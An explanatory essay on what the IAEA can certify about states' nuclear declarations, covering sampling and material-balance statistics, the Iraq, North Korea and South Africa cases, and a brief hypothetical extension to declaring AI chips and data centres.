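# What a verification body can certify about declarations: correctness, completeness and the broader conclusion

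## What can a verification body say about a declaration?

Some international agreements require a state to submit a declaration, a formal account of specified items, sites or activities, and allow inspectors to check it. The best-known verification body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna. It checks that states do not turn nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons, and calls these checks safeguards. In 2025 it applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out almost 3,000 verifications in the field, according to Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on the Agency's figures. Once a year it issues formal judgements called safeguards conclusions. For some states it concludes that all nuclear material stayed in peaceful use, for others only that the declared material did, and for a few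 it draws no conclusion.

Suppose a treaty obliges its members to declare every machine of a certain kind. One state declares 100 machines at five sites, 20 at each. Inspectors visit all five sites and find 20 machines at each, and all the serial numbers match the state's list.

The count confirms that all 100 machines were where the state said they were on the day of the visit, but it can't rule out a sixth site. If the state kept another 40 machines in a warehouse elsewhere in the country, the inspectors would have recorded the same figures. A state with such a warehouse would, if anything, take special care to keep the five declared sites in order.

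A declaration is correct if what the state declared is true, and complete if the state declared everything it had to. It can meet one standard without the other. If the state scrapped two machines at the third site and forgot to report it, the declaration is incorrect, though nothing is hidden. If the state left out the secret warehouse, the declaration is incomplete, though everything in it is true. If the state secretly moved two machines from the third site to the warehouse, the declaration is both incorrect and incomplete.

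A declaration that lists every site can still be incomplete, for example if it omits ten extra machines behind a locked door at the third site. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), which the Director General wrote to answer member states' questions about how the Agency plans its work, treats this as a separate problem. For states that have accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material, it lists three things the Agency tries to detect: diversion of declared material from declared places, undeclared production or processing at declared places, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. In the invented case, these correspond to the missing machines, the locked room and the warehouse.

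The definition of completeness covers only what the state "had to" declare, so nobody can judge whether a declaration is complete without knowing what the agreement required. If the treaty covered only machines above a certain size, a declaration could omit a warehouse full of smaller ones and still be complete.

### Four kinds of statement

After their visit the inspectors might report any of the following:

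1. The declared items are as the state described them.
2. We found no sign of anything undeclared.
3. Nothing is undeclared.
4. We cannot draw a conclusion.

To say that the declared items are as described, inspectors need access to the five sites and a reliable way of counting or measuring. They may still be wrong if they check only a sample or fail to recognise a dummy. But the state has told them where to look and what they should find.

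"We found no sign" describes the result of a search, while "nothing is undeclared" describes the whole country. How well the first statement supports the second depends on how good the search was. An inspectorate that spent an afternoon reading newspapers could truthfully report that it found no sign of a sixth site. So could one that studied satellite images for a year, traced every sale by the manufacturer and visited forty suspicious buildings, but only the second inspectorate's report would give much reason to think that there is no sixth site.

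Even a good search does not prove that a state has declared everything. If a search detects a hidden site four times out of five, then among 100 states that each hide a site, it would miss 20 on average. Those 20 would get the same "no sign" finding as a state that hides nothing. Inspectors could deduce "nothing is undeclared" from "we found no sign" only if their search never missed a hidden site.

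*IAEA Safeguards*, by Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues, traces how the wording of the IAEA's annual Safeguards Statement changed after the Agency began to publish one in 1979. The early statements generally reported that nobody had diverted the material under safeguards, or that the Agency had accounted for all of it. The discovery of undeclared nuclear material and facilities in Iraq then raised questions that, as Hibbs and colleagues stress, had nothing to do with the Agency's checks on declared material, which could have been flawless. In its statement for 1991, published in June 1992, the Agency still reported no sign of diversion of a significant quantity of the material under safeguards, but it now conceded that "non-compliance with agreements could occur without detection by the Agency", particularly at undeclared facilities. The earlier statements had covered only material under safeguards,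 so it was a mistake to read them as clearance for a whole country.

If the Agency's staff find no indication of diversion and no indication of undeclared material or activities in a state, the Agency now "concludes, on that basis" that all nuclear material throughout the state remained in peaceful activities. It reserves this "broader conclusion" for states that give it wide access. The phrase "on that basis" shows that the Agency infers the conclusion from what its staff searched, so the conclusion can be no stronger than the search.

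Sometimes inspectors cannot reach a conclusion. Under its rules, the IAEA may draw one only after it has carried out enough verification, evaluated all the relevant information it holds on the state and dealt with every anomaly, question and inconsistency. If inspectors cannot enter two of the five sites, they cannot tell whether 40 machines are missing or present. Iran is a current example. In January 2026 the Agency wrote to Iran that without declarations, reports on the affected facilities and access to check them, it would be unable to conclude that nobody had diverted declared material. The IAEA (2026) reported this to its Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees its work. Because the doubt concerned material that Iran had already declared, the Agency could not even state that the declaration was correct.

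Such a failure is not always the state's fault. In a statement to the Board in June, the EU (2026) regretted that the Agency could not draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine, where conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from some previously declared material. The Agency did reach a more limited conclusion and found nothing there that raised a proliferation concern.

### What each type of agreement allows the Agency to conclude

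The IAEA verifies what each state has undertaken, and undertakings differ, so it cannot always make the strongest statement its evidence would support. Most of these undertakings come from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and obliges all its other members to forgo nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards.

Non-nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty conclude comprehensive safeguards agreements, which cover all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the treaty, have item-specific agreements that cover only the material, facilities or equipment listed in them. The five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have voluntary offer agreements, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency applies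 safeguards to nuclear material in selected facilities.

Two further instruments modify these agreements. An additional protocol gives the Agency more information and access to more places. A small quantities protocol suspends many safeguards procedures for a state that has little or no nuclear material.

The table shows what this means for the Agency's yearly conclusion. The coverage and the wording, which is slightly shortened, come from the 2014 IAEA document. The numbers of states for 2025 come from Sada El-Balad or are calculated from its figures by subtraction.

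| Agreement | What safeguards cover | Strongest conclusion open to the Agency | States, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive, with additional protocol | All nuclear material in peaceful activities | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 138 |
| Comprehensive, without additional protocol | All nuclear material in peaceful activities | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 44 |
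| Item-specific | Specified material, facilities and other items | The items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities | 3 |
| Voluntary offer | Nuclear material in selected facilities | The material under safeguards there remained in peaceful activities, or left safeguards as the agreement allows | 5 |

The last two rows are easier to understand. If the invented state had an item-specific agreement that named its 100 machines, the warehouse would not be a breach, because the state never promised a complete list. The inspectors could report on the 100 machines but not on the country as a whole. Likewise, the Agency's yearly finding on India or the United States is not a judgement on that state's nuclear activities in general.

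The two rows for comprehensive agreements have the same coverage but different conclusions. A state without an additional protocol has still promised to declare all its nuclear material, and the Agency has what the standard agreement calls a "right and obligation" to see that safeguards apply to all of it. Before 1991 the Agency concentrated on declared material, but Hibbs and colleagues point out that this was a habit and that the law never required it. In February 1992 the Board confirmed that the Agency must give assurance about both the correctness and the completeness of declarations under comprehensive agreements. The IAEA says explicitly that the scope of the agreement stays the same when a state adds an additional protocol.

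The protocol gives the Agency additional means to check whether a declaration is complete. Without it, the Agency can evaluate whatever information it has on the state, ask for clarification, and, if the answers are inadequate, call for a special inspection. It does not regard this as enough to support a conclusion about undeclared material. The EU agrees, calling additional protocols indispensable for credible assurance that nothing is undeclared. The Agency can therefore have a legal duty to look into completeness but lack the tools to report on it. Having a protocol in force makes the broader conclusion possible but does not guarantee it. Of the 138 states that had one in force alongside a comprehensive agreement in 2025, 75 received the broader conclusion. For the other 63, the Agency was still evaluating whether anything was undeclared, and its conclusions covered only declared material.

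Of the 44 states without an additional protocol, 32 received the conclusion about declared material, 11 received no conclusion, and the Agency reported separately on Iran. The 11 received none because each still had a small quantities protocol in its original 1974 form. That text keeps only five paragraphs of the procedural part of the standard agreement in force, none of them on special inspections. The revised text of 2005 keeps 29 in force, including those on special inspections, and is not available to any state that has or plans a nuclear facility.

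For years the IAEA drew conclusions for states on the old text, but it has since stopped, citing the text's limits on verification and the long time since the Board offered states a replacement. Most of these states probably have almost nothing to declare, but the decision is still defensible because an inspectorate that has suspended most of its procedures has little basis for reporting what they would have shown. The number of states on the old text has also fallen, from 42 in 2014 to the 15 that the IAEA counted in 2024.

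The Safeguards Statement did not always show these distinctions. Until the report for 2003, the Agency generally issued one statement about safeguarded material in all countries, without specifying the type of agreement it was based on. Since then, it has grouped its findings by type of agreement and by whether the state has an additional protocol.

### Credible assurance and absolute assurance

The IAEA does not present even its strongest conclusion as a guarantee. It wrote in 2014 that it seeks to provide "credible assurance" under every type of agreement, because absolute assurance is impossible. In some of its early yearly reports, it had already cautioned that its statement was not absolute, and that the level of assurance depended on the type of agreement, the cooperation of the state and its facility operators, and the staff and equipment available to the Agency.

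A verification body cannot give absolute assurance. To do so, it would need inspectors at the five declared sites who check every machine, never make mistakes and never leave. It would also have to search every other building in the country continuously, since a warehouse that is empty in March may be full in April.

"Credible" is a much looser word, and the Agency defines it more precisely for declared facilities than for undeclared material in the state as a whole. It plans inspections of declared facilities around a stated probability of detecting the loss of a given amount of material within a given time. For undeclared material, the Agency commits in the 2014 document only to specifying the level of activity "in more general terms", and there is no comparable figure for its chance of detecting a hidden plant. The broader conclusion still has some value, but its credibility has to rest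 on an account of where the Agency looked and what it could have seen there.

### The same question for AI chips and data centres

The reasoning in the five-site case also applies to machines that are not nuclear. Suppose that states agreed to declare their large data centres and the specialised chips on which companies train and run AI systems. An AI inspectorate, for now hypothetical, could visit the declared buildings, count the chips and compare the count with the declaration. It would then know whether the declaration was correct for those buildings, but its count would not include chips in a building that the state had kept off the list.

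The drafters of such an agreement would also face the choice that separates the rows of the table. If they listed particular data centres, the inspectorate would have a mandate to report only on those. If they obliged each state to declare all chips above some level of performance, undeclared compute (chips or data centres that a state had to declare but did not) would be a violation, and governments would expect the inspectorate to say whether there was any. The nuclear agreements show that a treaty can create that duty long before anyone has the means to carry it out. Whether an AI inspectorate could acquire the means depends on how visible a data centre is from outside, who keeps records of chip sales, and how easily the hardware can be moved between buildings, which cannot be learned from experience with uranium.

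## How do inspectors check that a declaration is correct?

Inspectors can check a declaration of 100 machines by counting them. Nuclear material is harder to check because only some of it comes in separate pieces. A reactor's fuel assembly has its own identification number, but the uranium inside it was once a gas in a cylinder and then a powder in a drum. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and reprocessing plants dissolve the used fuel to separate it. Declarations of bulk material list weights, so inspectors have to measure the material.

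The IAEA's main method is nuclear material accountancy, in which inspectors compare a facility's records with one another and then with the material itself. The *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines the terms and formulas. Seals, cameras and automatic monitors supplement accountancy, mostly by covering the time between visits.

### The books and the stock

A facility consists of one or more material balance areas, zones for which the operator accounts for everything that enters, leaves or stays. The operator keeps two sets of records for each area. Accounting records show how much material of each type is present, where it is and what has changed. Operating records show how the plant ran. For a reactor, they include the heat it produced, which inspectors can use to calculate how much plutonium should have formed in the fuel. To hide some of that plutonium, an operator would have to falsify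 both sets of records consistently.

Inspectors compare the two sets of records, look at the delivery receipts and laboratory results behind the entries, and check the operator's records against the state's reports to the Agency. *Drawing Safeguards Conclusions* (Stevens, 2011), a presentation for an IAEA training course, lists this comparison among the basic inspection tasks. The Agency also matches shipments with receipts. If one operator ships a drum listed at 100 kg and the receiving operator measures 95 kg, someone must explain the 5 kg difference.

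The book inventory is the amount that should be in the area according to the records. It equals the stock at the last stocktaking, plus everything that has come in since, minus everything that has gone out. When the operator next takes stock and lists every item, inspectors come at the same time or soon after to check the list against what is there.

For many items, inspectors can use instruments that leave the material intact. Plutonium gives off neutrons and gamma rays, which show how much is present and of what kind. Used fuel glows blue under water, and inspectors looking into the pool through a special viewer can use the glow to tell real fuel from a dummy. For the most precise results, they weigh an item, take a small sample and send it to the Agency's laboratories at Seibersdorf in Austria for chemical analysis.

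Inspectors need several methods because an operator can falsify an item to different degrees. All or most of the material may be missing (a gross defect), a fraction of it (a partial defect), or only a very small part (a bias defect). A quick radiation reading will reveal an empty can, but detecting a 1% shortfall may require laboratory analysis. Inspectors also test the operator's own instruments, for example by having the operator measure a standard that the Agency supplies.

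An operator could also borrow material from another facility during an inspection, so that the inspectors count it twice. The Agency can counter this by inspecting both facilities at the same time.

### How much must be missing, and how soon must inspectors notice?

According to Hibbs and colleagues, before 1991 the Agency quantified its aim of detecting diversion by specifying an amount of material, a time, a probability of detection and a probability of false alarm.

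The usual goal quantity for an inspection is the significant quantity, which the IAEA defines as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility that a state could make a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It allows for losses during manufacture, so it differs from a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. The significant quantity is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235.

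The time depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. The table's estimates of this conversion time are the same in the 2001 and 2022 editions of the glossary. The timeliness goals in the last column come from the 2001 edition. The IAEA set these goals for states without the broader conclusion and allowed longer ones for states with it.

| Starting material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal (2001) |
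|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in unirradiated compounds and mixtures | as above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The 2022 edition no longer has these fixed goals in its list of safeguards concepts. It keeps the idea of timely detection but describes detection time as an estimate that planners use to decide how often to carry out each check. The one-month goal for metal was longer than the conversion time, which the Agency estimates at 7 to 10 days. A state that removed the metal just after a monthly inspection could therefore have finished the parts about three weeks before the next one. The estimate assumes that the state already has all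 the necessary workshops and has tested its processes, and it leaves out the time to transport the material and assemble the weapon.

The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reports that the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, called the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium technically indefensible and proposed cutting them by a factor of about eight. That would make the significant quantity of plutonium about 1 kg. This matters because the goal quantity determines how much inspectors have to check.

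### How many items do inspectors have to check?

Suppose a store holds 1,000 cans with 0.1 kg of plutonium in each. To obtain 8 kg, the state would have to replace 80 cans with dummies. An inspector who then picks one can at random has a 92% chance of picking a genuine one. If inspectors pick 29 cans at random, the chance that all 29 are genuine is about 9%, so they have a better than 90% chance of finding at least one dummy without checking the other 971 cans.

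The Agency's formula for the number of items to check is

n = N(1 − β^(1/d)), rounded up,

where N is the number of items, β is the chance of missing the diversion that the inspectors accept, and d is the number of items that the state must falsify to reach the goal quantity. If inspectors check n of the N items, any one dummy escapes with a probability of 1 − n/N, and all d of them escape with a probability of roughly (1 − n/N)^d. To get the formula, set this equal to β and solve for n. In the example, d is 8 divided by 0.1, or 80. The 80th root of 0.1 is about 0.9716, which gives n = 1,000 × 0.0284 = 28.4, and so 29 cans.

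The number of items inspectors must check depends heavily on how much each one contains. If the cans held 2 kg each, the state would need to empty only four, and inspectors would have to check 438 of the 1,000 for the same 90% chance. At 8 kg a can, they would have to check 900. Lowering the goal quantity also raises the number. With a goal of 1 kg, as the American critics proposed, inspectors in the original store would have to check 206 cans instead of 29.

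The Agency's common verification levels are detection probabilities of 90%, 50% and 20%, which require checking 29, 9 and 3 cans in the original store. A single visit that checks 3 of the 1,000 cans would probably miss the dummies. But if the dummies stayed in place and the inspectors drew a new random sample of 3 cans every month, they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy over twelve visits.

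All these figures assume that inspectors recognise a dummy when they pick one. If their instrument identified only four dummies out of five, the chance of detection with 29 cans would fall to about 85%. A cautious state would make recognition harder by taking its 8 kg evenly from all 1,000 cans, removing 8% of the plutonium from each. Inspectors could then catch the state by checking any one can, but only with an instrument that reliably detects an 8% shortfall. Inspectors therefore use quick methods on many of the items in a sample and precise methods on a few.

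The formula works for anything that comes in countable items, AI chips included. It doesn't work for a liquid in a pipe.

### Material unaccounted for

Random sampling is a good defence against an operator who removes plutonium but leaves it on the books. The operator could instead enter the true, smaller stock and let the loss show up as a discrepancy. The Agency calls that discrepancy material unaccounted for, or MUF:

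MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts the period with 500 kg, receives 300 kg, ships 280 kg and ends with 517 kg, its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg. If the material consists of separate items, MUF should be zero, and any other figure points to a problem such as an accounting mistake. In a bulk plant, inspectors expect MUF to differ from zero even if nobody has taken anything, because every weight and concentration measurement has some error. MUF can also be negative, which means the plant ended the period with more measured material than its records account for.

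Inspectors must therefore decide whether a MUF is larger than measurement error can explain. They estimate the standard deviation of MUF, σ, from the uncertainties of all the measurements behind it. If nothing is missing, MUF will usually follow a bell curve around zero, and in 5% of cases it will exceed 1.645σ by chance. An inspectorate that accepts a 5% false-alarm rate can set its alarm threshold there.

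Suppose the operator has removed exactly 1.645σ. The results scatter around that value, so half of them fall below the threshold and the inspectors miss the loss half the time. For the result to land above the threshold 95% of the time, the loss has to be another 1.645σ larger, for a total of 3.29σ, or about 3.3 standard deviations.

This may be good enough for a small plant, but the limit grows with the amount of material. The IAEA lists an expected uncertainty of 1% for closing the balance at a plutonium reprocessing plant. For a large plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and closes its balance annually, σ is 80 kg. The smallest loss that inspectors would detect 95% of the time is then about 263 kg, or about 33 significant quantities. If someone removed one significant quantity, the alarm would go off about 6% of the time, hardly more often than if nothing had been removed.

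Changing the assumptions does not make the method adequate. The Agency gives 1% as an example of a suitable false-alarm rate in its 2022 glossary, and at that rate the limit rises to about 318 kg. The 1% measurement uncertainty dates from the 1970s, and a modern plant may do better, but the operator would have to reduce it to about 0.03% to bring the limit down to 8 kg. With 1% uncertainty, only a plant handling less than about 240 kg of plutonium a year could meet the goal.

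Measuring more often has limited value. Repetition averages out random errors, but not the error of a scale that always reads slightly high. More frequent stocktaking would make a sudden large removal easier to see, because less material passes through the plant between two balances, but it would help less against an operator who takes a little every week. The Agency looks at trends over successive periods to catch these slow losses, though a persistent measurement error can also produce a trend.

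An operator can also shrink a suspicious MUF on paper by overstating how much material went into waste. Inspectors will miss the false entry unless they check the waste, which is hard to measure. The expected measurement uncertainty for a separate waste store is 25%.

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made the weakness widely known in a 1990 paper for the Washington-based Nuclear Control Institute. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, he argued that technical and political obstacles kept the Agency from meeting its own detection goals at large plants that reprocess plutonium or make fuel from it. He also considered it reasonable to treat the goals as performance criteria for effective safeguards. On that view, safeguards at these plants did not work as well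 as claimed. If the goals are only aids to planning, however, the Agency can miss them at a plant and still have adequate control, provided that its other measures compensate.

The IAEA acknowledges in its 2022 glossary that where stocks or throughput are very large, it has only a low probability of detecting a diversion that the operator hides in material unaccounted for (MUF). It therefore combines accountancy with other measures.

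### Seals, cameras and continuity of knowledge

Most of these measures maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of what has happened to an item since inspectors last verified it. After checking the store of 1,000 cans, inspectors can put a seal on the door and point a camera at it. If the seal is intact a year later and the camera has recorded nobody entering, they have good reason to believe the contents are unchanged, so they need to remeasure fewer cans, or none.

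Nobody should be able to open or replace a seal without leaving a trace, but a seal does not lock the container. The simpler type is a wire or fibre-optic loop joined by a body with a unique number and markings, which inspectors can check on site or at headquarters. Electronic seals monitor their own loop continuously and log each opening and closing. Inspectors must also examine the container, since a thief could cut through the back wall without touching the seal. For material that is difficult to measure again, the Agency normally uses two independent measures, such as a seal and a camera, so that the record continues if one fails.

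Declarations are harder to check at large plants because the material has to keep moving. The Agency can install instruments that measure material and record its movements without an inspector present, and radiation detectors at openings through which someone could carry it out. It can then compare the operator's declared events with the instrument records almost as the events happen. Standard safeguards agreements also allow continuous inspection at plants that handle large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, with inspectors observing the key operations. Inspectors also check the building against its declared design and repeat the check periodically, which should make it harder to add an undeclared pipe or exit.

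Together, these measures mean the operator has to get around much more than an uncertain material balance. Someone who wants 8 kg of plutonium has to get it out of the process and the building past detectors, cameras and possibly people. It is hard to say how much this improves the odds of detection. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA stated that it could quantify the probability of detection for accountancy, but it made no such claim for cameras and seals.

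A broken seal or a dark camera does not prove that anything is missing, because staff sometimes break seals by accident or in an emergency. The Agency settles such cases by verifying the material. This works for cans in a store, because inspectors can draw a new sample. In a large reprocessing plant, verification depends on a material balance that cannot detect the loss of 8 kg, so a gap in the record is more serious there. A gap can also be serious elsewhere if inspectors cannot get back to the material, as in Iran, where the Agency has lost continuity of knowledge.

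Miller's criticism of accountancy at large plants therefore still holds, and the Agency, in its reply, asks governments to rely on observation where measurement is inadequate. That may be reasonable, but it makes the finding for such a plant weaker than the finding for a sealed store, even though the yearly conclusion about declared material is worded the same way for both.

### The list and the access

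Bytchkov and Carlson describe in *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture* how the Agency originally drew its conclusions separately for each material balance area. A state that spread a diversion over several areas would gain nothing against random sampling, but it would be harder to catch with material balances. If it took 4 kg from each of two identical stores and inspectors checked 29 cans in each, they would still have about a 90% chance of finding a dummy. If it took half of the 263 kg from each of two large plants, the chance that at least one balance triggered an alarm would fall from 95% to about 75%.

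Sampling works here because the inspectors know how many cans there are and can reach every one. Suppose the operator of the original store keeps 100 of the 1,000 cans in a locked room and refuses to let the inspectors in. All 80 dummies could be in that room, and then the inspectors would have no chance of detecting the diversion, even if they measured each of the other 900 cans perfectly. The same happens if the operator learns in advance which cans they will choose.

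Inspectors can notice that they have missed cans in a locked room, because the list shows 1,000 cans and they have seen only 900. But they draw their sample from that list, so it would never include cans the operator had left off, just as the count at the five declared sites could not include the secret warehouse.

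## Why does a correct declaration not show that nothing was left out?

Better instruments and more staff will not help inspectors find what the state's list omits as long as they draw their samples from that list. They could try making their own list of buildings and sampling from that instead. Suppose a country has 50,000 buildings large enough for a small secret plant, and one of them contains such a plant. With N = 50,000 and d = 1, the Agency's sampling formula gives n = 45,000 for a 90% chance of finding it. In the store of 1,000 cans, a sample of 29 was enough because 8% of the cans were dummies. With only one building to find, inspectors who choose at random have to enter nearly all 50,000, and the state could move the equipment in the meantime.

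Inspectors therefore need a reason to look in one place rather than another. It may come from outside, such as a satellite image or a tip from another government, or from the declared material itself. A plant that separates plutonium also produces waste, and a plant that enriches uranium (raises its share of uranium-235) uses natural uranium and electricity. If the declared quantities are inconsistent, the state may have left something out, even if every declared item is in its place. Between 1991 and 1993, the Agency found out in Iraq, North Korea and South Africa how much it could learn from such evidence.

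### Iraq

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and IAEA inspectors were still checking its declared material in 1990. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave them a much wider mandate in resolution 687. As the IAEA describes it, they were to inspect Iraq's clandestine weapons programme on site and destroy, remove or disable its components. They found installations that Iraq had never declared. In late June they photographed trucks carrying away parts of calutrons, large electromagnetic machines for enriching uranium. On 18 July the IAEA Board condemned Iraq for breaching its agreement.

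An undeclared programme with its own uranium and buildings can run without affecting the declared accounts. The Agency could search Iraq for such a programme the way it did only because Iraq had lost a war.

The discovery also exposed a weakness in the Agency's yearly statement. The statement for 1990, issued before the discoveries, reported no sign that anyone had diverted "safeguarded nuclear material". In *The Future of Nuclear Verification*, a speech from 1997, his last year as the Agency's Director General, Hans Blix explained that the phrase meant material that states had actually placed under safeguards. Readers could also take it to mean all the material that states were obliged to place there, and Blix admitted that in this sense the statement went beyond what the Agency could testify to. He said in its defence that member governments knew what the inspections covered, but acknowledged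 that outsiders found such careful wording obscure and could easily misread it.

In its statement for 1991, the Agency referred instead to material "placed under Agency safeguards" and recorded that Iraq had not declared some of its activities. It admitted that violations could go undetected, particularly at undeclared facilities, because of its limited information and its own existing practices. It also reported that the Board was discussing how to get the Agency much more information. In the statements for 1992 to 1998, as Hibbs and colleagues describe, the Agency kept its finding on declared material separate from the question of what might be undeclared.

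### North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement came into force only on 10 April 1992. On 4 May it submitted its initial report, a state's first declaration of its nuclear material. The report included a small quantity of plutonium from a nearly finished reprocessing plant at the Nyongbyon nuclear centre. North Korea said it had separated this plutonium in a single campaign in 1990, from damaged fuel rods of a small reactor.

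Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste left from separating it. Plutonium is a mixture of isotopes whose proportions depend on how long the fuel was in the reactor. If product and waste come from the same fuel, plutonium traces in the waste should have the same proportions as the product. Inconsistencies began to appear in July 1992, and Blix explained them to the Security Council in April 1993 (IAEA 1993). The waste indicated that there was plutonium North Korea had not declared, and the plutonium indicated that there was waste the inspectors had not seen. He compared the two to mismatched gloves, each of which must have a partner somewhere. The analyses also suggested several separation campaigns instead of one.

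An inspector who had only weighed the declared plutonium might not have noticed anything wrong. But the samples could not show how much plutonium was missing from the declaration, and Blix told the Council that it might be grams or kilograms. Since the significant quantity is 8 kg, the undeclared plutonium could have been residue from a laboratory experiment or a large part of the material for a bomb.

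The inspectors looked for the waste because it is much harder to hide than the plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium take up no more space than a fist, while Blix put the waste at about 200 cubic metres per kilogram, or 1,600 cubic metres for 8 kg. In September 1992 North Korea let Agency officials briefly visit a building near the plant, where they saw a single storey containing some military equipment. Satellite pictures taken during its construction, which another party gave the Agency, showed a lower storey that landscaping had since hidden. Other pictures, taken that autumn, showed a site laid out like a nuclear waste store being covered with earth and planted with trees and shrubs.

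The Agency first asked to visit both places informally, and North Korea did not agree. On 9 February 1993 the Agency requested a special inspection, which the standard agreement allows when the information a state provides is inadequate. It had never before requested one for an undeclared site. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the Agency was relying on information from a third party. The Agency replied that its own samples had raised the doubts and that it could not then ignore what it knew about the sites. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and found that the Agency could not verify that no material had been diverted.

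Over a year later, the IAEA (1994) reported that the inconsistencies remained and that it still had no access. The evidence showed that the declaration could not be right as it stood, but only further samples could have settled what was missing. The inspectors had that evidence only because North Korea had declared the reprocessing plant and let them take samples there. If North Korea had kept the plant secret, as Iraq did with its hidden installations, the inspectors would have had no plutonium and waste to compare.

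### South Africa

South Africa had enriched uranium outside safeguards for years before its comprehensive agreement came into force on 16 September 1991. The IAEA's General Conference, the annual meeting of all its members, asked the Director General to verify that the country's inventory was complete. To do that, the Agency had to work out how much enriched uranium South Africa ought to have.

The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how a team of senior staff checked whether South Africa's declaration was complete. South Africa first offered the operating records of its closed pilot enrichment plant. The team considered these insufficient, so South Africa added accounting records, figures for electricity consumption since 1980, records from a second plant, and data on past imports and losses. Safeguards agreements require states to keep records for only five years,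 but many of these happened to survive from the mid-1970s. The team checked randomly chosen records for consistency and looked closely at periods when output had fluctuated.

For each enrichment plant, the team calculated a uranium-235 balance. Enrichment divides natural uranium into a small enriched product and a large amount of depleted uranium without creating any uranium-235, so the uranium-235 in those two streams should add up to what went in. If some is missing, it could be in bombs, or the apparent loss could come from a measurement error in the depleted uranium. For example, if a hypothetical plant processes 100 tonnes of natural uranium into highly enriched uranium, nearly all of it comes out as depleted uranium. If the operator's measurement of the uranium-235 content of that depleted uranium is wrong by 0.025 percentage points, the balance is off by about 25 kg, which is one significant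 quantity.

South Africa had measured its enriched uranium carefully but had no formal measurement controls for the depleted uranium, which it regarded as nearly worthless. Both plants' balances showed an apparent discrepancy. In September 1992 the team nevertheless reported that it had found "no evidence" that the list of facilities or the inventory of material was incomplete.

On 24 March 1993 South Africa's president announced that the country had built nuclear weapons and then given them up. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), South Africa had completed six devices and partly built a seventh. By 6 September 1991, ten days before the agreement came into force, it had melted down all the highly enriched uranium from them and returned it to its Atomic Energy Corporation.

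The team's 1992 conclusion could still have been correct. South Africa's initial report had to list the nuclear material it held on 30 September 1991, and by then the uranium from the weapons was back in the declared stock, so the list could be complete without mentioning what the material had once been for. The team also visited Vastrap that year, an air force range in the Kalahari desert, where it saw a corrugated-metal building and took environmental samples. It reported no evidence that anyone had used the place to test nuclear explosives. In 1993 the Agency learned that South Africa had dug two shafts there for that purpose in the 1970s. The Agency has described the shafts as prepared for tests and mentioned no test, so the earlier finding was still accurate, but it did not show that Vastrap had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

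After the announcement, the team could investigate the weapons programme directly. South Africa let the team into every facility it asked to see, including some that South Africa had not listed. Team members had also reviewed thousands of production records again to work out what the pilot plant could have made, given its shutdowns and the chemical losses peculiar to its design. These clarifications reduced the discrepancy there to a size that ordinary uncertainty in the records could explain.

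The Agency then stated some conclusions more confidently than others. It found it "reasonable to conclude" that the highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced was consistent with the declared amount. An audit of transfers showed that the weapons makers had returned everything they had received. For natural and depleted uranium, nobody had kept records of what went into the programme, and the Agency wrote only that it saw no indication that substantial amounts were unaccounted for. The discrepancy at the second plant, which made low enriched uranium, was still unresolved, and the team had given it lower priority.

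This is probably about as well as an inspectorate can do after the fact, and it depended on South Africa, which supplied nearly all the records. The team could test those records against one another and against measurements of the uranium, but South Africa had destroyed most of the programme's classified documents by the day before the announcement. Even in this case, the Agency did not state that everything had been declared. Blix later cited the case as an example of the Agency's caution, and added that even in Iraq, with extreme rights of access and intelligence from governments, the chance of detection was "never 100%".

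### From the Board's decisions to the additional protocol

The Board acted before these cases ended. In September 1991 it asked for verification that South Africa's inventory was correct and complete. It extended this standard to comprehensive agreements in general in February 1992 and applied it to North Korea in February 1993. These decisions met resistance. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1997), some states believed that the Agency should verify declarations and not go on "fishing expeditions" for undeclared material, and the Agency's use of intelligence from other governments was a sensitive matter.

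At the end of 1993, the IAEA's staff began Programme 93+2, a plan to strengthen safeguards that was meant to take two years. According to *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (IAEA, 2013), they believed that existing agreements already allowed some of the proposed measures, including environmental sampling (testing for tiny traces of nuclear material) and the use of satellite images, but thought they might need further legal authority for others.

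In March 1995 the Board endorsed the general direction of the programme and repeated that safeguards under comprehensive agreements should verify both correctness and completeness. In June it took note of the plan to go ahead with the measures that needed no new authority. A committee open to all member states began negotiating the remaining measures in 1996, and in May 1997 the Board approved the resulting Model Additional Protocol.

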